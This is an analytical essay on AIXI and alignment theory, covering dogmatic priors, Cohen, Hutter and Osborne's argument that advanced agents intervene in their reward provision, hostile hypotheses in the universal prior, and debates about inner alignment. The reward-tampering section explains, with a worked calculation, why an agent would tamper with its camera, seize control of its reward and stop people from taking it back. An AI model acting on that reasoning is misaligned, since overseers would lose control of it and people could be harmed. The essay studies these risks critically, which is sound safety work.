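Changing the reference machine costs a predictor only a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent has no comparable protection. Take any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy, such as always doing nothing. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. Then combine them:

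$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The new mixture is still universal. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so no percept can change the ratio of their weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure that it is in ν. Deviating is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as the policy's expected reward under ξ is above 0.01.

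Leike and Hutter describe a dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a particular policy because it expects to be punished for deviating. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and the policy predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI would then average 1/3 per bit, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. The expected punishment would not deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, because it would come later.

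The same machine does almost no harm to a predictor. The new mixture gives every string at least 1/200 of the probability that ξ gives it, so its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by less than eight bits. The predictor learns whether each prediction was right, whereas the agent never tests its beliefs about the actions it avoids.

Another construction makes AIXI indifferent to everything it does. Suppose the agent has two actions and a lifetime of *m* cycles. The first *m* bits of each program determine in which cycles the machine swaps the agent's actions. Every pattern of swaps has the same total weight, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of *m* bits or fewer. The effect also disappears if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same.

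The dogmatic machine is harder to exclude. A designer could accept only machines that can simulate an ordinary machine, and be simulated by it, using short interpreters. But with an ε of 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to simulate an ordinary one. The interpreter for the opposite direction has to describe the policy, but that description is short if the policy is to do nothing. The test also depends on which machine counts as ordinary. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

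These results also affect AIXI's status as an upper limit on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues base this status on the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest score when it and the score use the same reference machine. When the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the lowest possible, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

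Leike and Hutter point out that this problem affects Bayesian agents in general if the starting weights are arbitrary, so incomputability isn't its cause. Leike later adapted the proof to classes of environments that do not include the mixture itself. The theorems show only that bad machines exist, so an ordinary programming language may work well. But a travel assistant with a dogmatic prior against asking questions would book the coach forever, and its experience would never correct it. Forced exploration would help but could lead the agent into traps.

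### Intervening in the provision of reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from a signal cannot separate the signal from what it is supposed to represent. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The example assumes away the problem of judging how good the world is.

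Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Under the intended one, the reward is the number on the box. Under the other, the reward is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will then be 1, because it depends on what the camera reads.

The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the intended hypothesis is probably right. Suppose it gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.9, honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, and 100 cycles remain. If the intended hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.1 in missed work by running the test. If the other hypothesis is true, the agent can leave the paper in place and gain 0.4 per cycle. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4.

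The full argument predicts that a sufficiently advanced agent would seize control of its reward, with catastrophic results for people. It makes six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis.
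4. Testing the hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to discover that tampering works. The last two concern whether it can gain control of the reward signal and stop people from taking it back. Even after the reward reaches its maximum, the agent can keep using resources to make interference less likely.

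None of these assumptions requires unlimited computation, so the argument applies to computable agents that satisfy them. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen discusses how likely the assumptions are to hold. Using deliberately optimistic figures, Cohen gives a 40% chance that the second assumption fails for at least 40% of the dangerously advanced agents that people build without trying to avoid the problem, but only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption.

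Critics object that training with rewards shapes a system's behaviour without making reward its goal. A chess program, for example, might try to win rather than to get reward. Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. If an agent has 50 attempts at each of many unfamiliar video games, it has to work out what earns points and then do it. This shows that a very capable agent must be able to investigate where its reward comes from. Cohen expects the agent to do so in every setting, but this is less clear, because it could use this method in new games and have other goals elsewhere.

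Giving a value learner a strong enough bias towards the intended hypothesis would violate the argument's third assumption and could prevent the test. The designer would have to supply that bias, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer needs normative assumptions.

### Hypotheses with hostile designers

Some researchers worry that the universal prior itself favours hypotheses that someone has designed to mislead the agent. Paul Christiano set out the argument in 2016. It runs roughly as follows:

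1. A program that predicts an agent's percepts by simulating our universe needs the laws of physics and a description of where to find the agent's sensors. That description may be long.
2. Other short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants may realise that agents elsewhere use the universal prior, and that programs simulating their own universe are among the hypotheses.
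3. The inhabitants choose an easily described place in their universe and write there the percepts of an agent they want to influence.
4. A program that simulates their universe and reads that place predicts the agent's percepts correctly, until the inhabitants change the output at a moment that matters to them.

Which hypothesis gets more weight depends on how many bits each takes to describe, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the laws of either universe take 500 bits. Locating the agent's camera in our universe takes another 300, for a total of 800. In the other universe, locating the output takes 50 bits, and picking out the right agent from all those the inhabitants imitate takes 200, for a total of 750. The hostile hypothesis then has 2^50 times as much weight as the true one. If picking out the agent took 260 bits instead, the true hypothesis would have about 1,000 times as much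 weight as the hostile one.

Supporters say that the inhabitants would imitate only agents with important decisions to make, so picking out the right one takes fewer bits. Sceptics answer that a program simulating our universe could use the same shortcut, for instance by looking for the sensors of an unusually influential computer. The inhabitants would also have to work out in detail what a distant agent sees, and they might have better uses for their resources. The weights are incomputable, so nobody can settle the dispute by calculating them.

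The hostile hypotheses can do only limited damage to a predictor, even if they have more weight than the true hypothesis. With 2^50 times its weight, they can add roughly 50 bits to the predictor's total log loss before the evidence outweighs them. But one wrong prediction at the wrong moment could lead an agent to do something irreversible, and the agent might never discover that its predictions about actions it avoids are false.

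Wyeth writes that a hostile hypothesis with too much weight could give AIXI a lasting false belief about how its rewards arise. The agent would still maximise expected reward, but would appear to have learned the wrong goal. Another commenter on Wyeth's post says researchers first described this kind of failure in the AIXI framework, but doubts it is a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

Assuming unlimited computation is most likely to mislead in this dispute. Under the speed prior *S*<sub>Kt</sub>, a simulation that takes 10^60 steps loses about 200 bits of weight. An exact simulation of our universe would also be heavily penalised, so a limited predictor would probably rely on faster, rougher models. These could still contain a rule that fits all the evidence so far and fails later, but a hostile civilisation would not be needed to produce it.

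### What to demand of an ideal

Leike and Hutter's requirement that an ideal be limit computable excludes some versions of AIXI but allows near-optimal AIXI. AIXI Labs defends this kind of ideal against the stricter demand that researchers study only algorithms that are fast even in the worst case. It calls this "too restrictive" because AI has always used learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case. If efficient algorithms with proofs existed for such general environments, AIXI Labs would study those instead. It thinks that building a theory of safety on efficient algorithms would basically mean replacing deep learning.

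Wyeth tentatively believes that AIXI is the smallest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. AIXI Labs explains that textbook theories of learning from reward assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. These theories therefore leave out the central question of how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without letting it corrupt the teaching.

This is a good reason to study environments with traps, but some of the problems can be studied without AIXI. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses an ordinary world with a fixed list of possible states and no universal mixture. AIXI is more useful for questions about agents that learn and act at the same time, such as when they would test their own reward signal.

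Genewein and colleagues suggest comparing universal AI theory with thermodynamics, which does not directly show an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. It does set efficiency limits that engineers can measure their engines against. The corresponding limit for AIXI is incomputable and depends on the reference machine. Genewein and colleagues also say that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

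*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats AIXI as a good theoretical model of an agent separate from its environment, and contrasts such agents with ones that are part of the world they reason about. Wyeth thinks this limitation may matter less while AI develops gradually. So far, AI has contributed to its own improvement mostly by speeding up software engineering, which is not much like an agent rewriting itself. Wyeth also argues that AIXI's separation of prediction from planning suits current systems, because pretrained networks output explicit probabilities. But further training with rewards produces behaviour without an explicit plan that anyone can inspect, so AIXI may still make a system's reasoning seem more accessible to developers than it is.

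### Given goals and signalled goals

One commenter on Wyeth's post objects that AIXI takes its goal as given. A developer who trains a neural network cannot write a goal directly into it, and the network may end up pursuing something other than what the training rewarded, which researchers call a failure of inner alignment. Wyeth replies that AIXI still has to learn how its rewards arise, so false beliefs about them can produce similar behaviour. This answers only part of the objection, because AIXI always maximises expected reward as it understands it, while a trained system might not pursue reward at all.

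Wyeth describes three ways this could happen. Rewards might stop when training ends, the system might reconsider its goal as it becomes more capable, or it might have been pursuing a substitute that matched reward only under familiar conditions. Wyeth doubts the last two, arguing that a system that keeps its skills under new conditions should also keep its goal. That may be right, but it needs evidence, because a system could remain just as skilled while pursuing the substitute.

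A commenter on AIXI Labs's announcement described rewards as signals of what developers want. The commenter accepts that researchers can define a series of agents that converges to AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that real training produces such a series. In the problem AIXI solves, the reward is only a quantity to maximise, so it isn't surprising that a perfect solution ignores what developers meant the reward to signal. Developers can get the signal right more easily on short tasks, and the commenter expects them to move to longer tasks only if rewards still convey what they want.

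Wyeth expects laboratories to run systems on longer tasks while the systems continue to learn and receive frequent rewards. The disagreement is therefore partly about how developers will train future systems. The commenter suggests studying a series of agents that get progressively better at working out what people want, to see whether one suddenly starts to ignore the signal as AIXI would. Finding a realistic series in which this happens would strengthen the case for using AIXI as a guide.

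The same commenter questions the part of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that deals with assistance games, pointing out that people know they learn about others only through their eyes and ears, yet still learn what others want. This fairly challenges the idea that understanding one's own sensors must undermine value learning. But people may succeed because they share normative assumptions, and a machine would need some source for these.

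### Universal induction and constant factors

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues gave a more general argument for keeping the incomputable ideal, at least for prediction. Suppose an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and a learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0. For example, the observations fit the function that returns its input, which gives 0 there, just as well as the remainder of *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) after division by 19, which gives 9.

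Experience with earlier problems does not remove the difficulty, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is also a learning problem. Evolution does not remove it either, because if a population started with every possible function equally represented, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth. Every successful learner therefore starts with some bias that did not come from data. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the only known answer is their preference for programs that are short given all existing information.

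*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* has a title that is stronger than its argument. The paper shows that some initial bias is necessary and that the bias it proposes comes with a strong guarantee, but it does not rule out a different explanation of how networks generalise. Sterkenburg's doubts about any universal method of prediction also remain.

The guarantee does not solve the problems of agents and values. It limits a predictor's loss on the data it receives, but a dogmatic agent never collects data about the actions it avoids. Access to all existing writing might shorten the reasonable account of a person's values, but that account still could not be much shorter than the degenerate ones, because a short program can turn any correct account into a degenerate one.

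Constant factors matter for the same reason. Ten extra bits of description length add at most ten bits to a predictor's total loss. For a value learner choosing between a reward function and its opposite, ten bits can mean odds of 1,000 to 1 against the right one, and nothing the person does would correct those odds. For this reason, Wyeth expects AIXI to be more useful for keeping agents under control than for aligning their values.

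Wyeth also doubts that any approach should aim directly at value alignment. Even researchers who understood exactly how training shapes a network would have to recognise the right way to extend human values to new situations, and it is not clear how they could. Wyeth prefers a system that keeps asking for clarification, but that system would still need a rule for interpreting the answers, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that such a rule cannot be derived from behaviour and simplicity alone.
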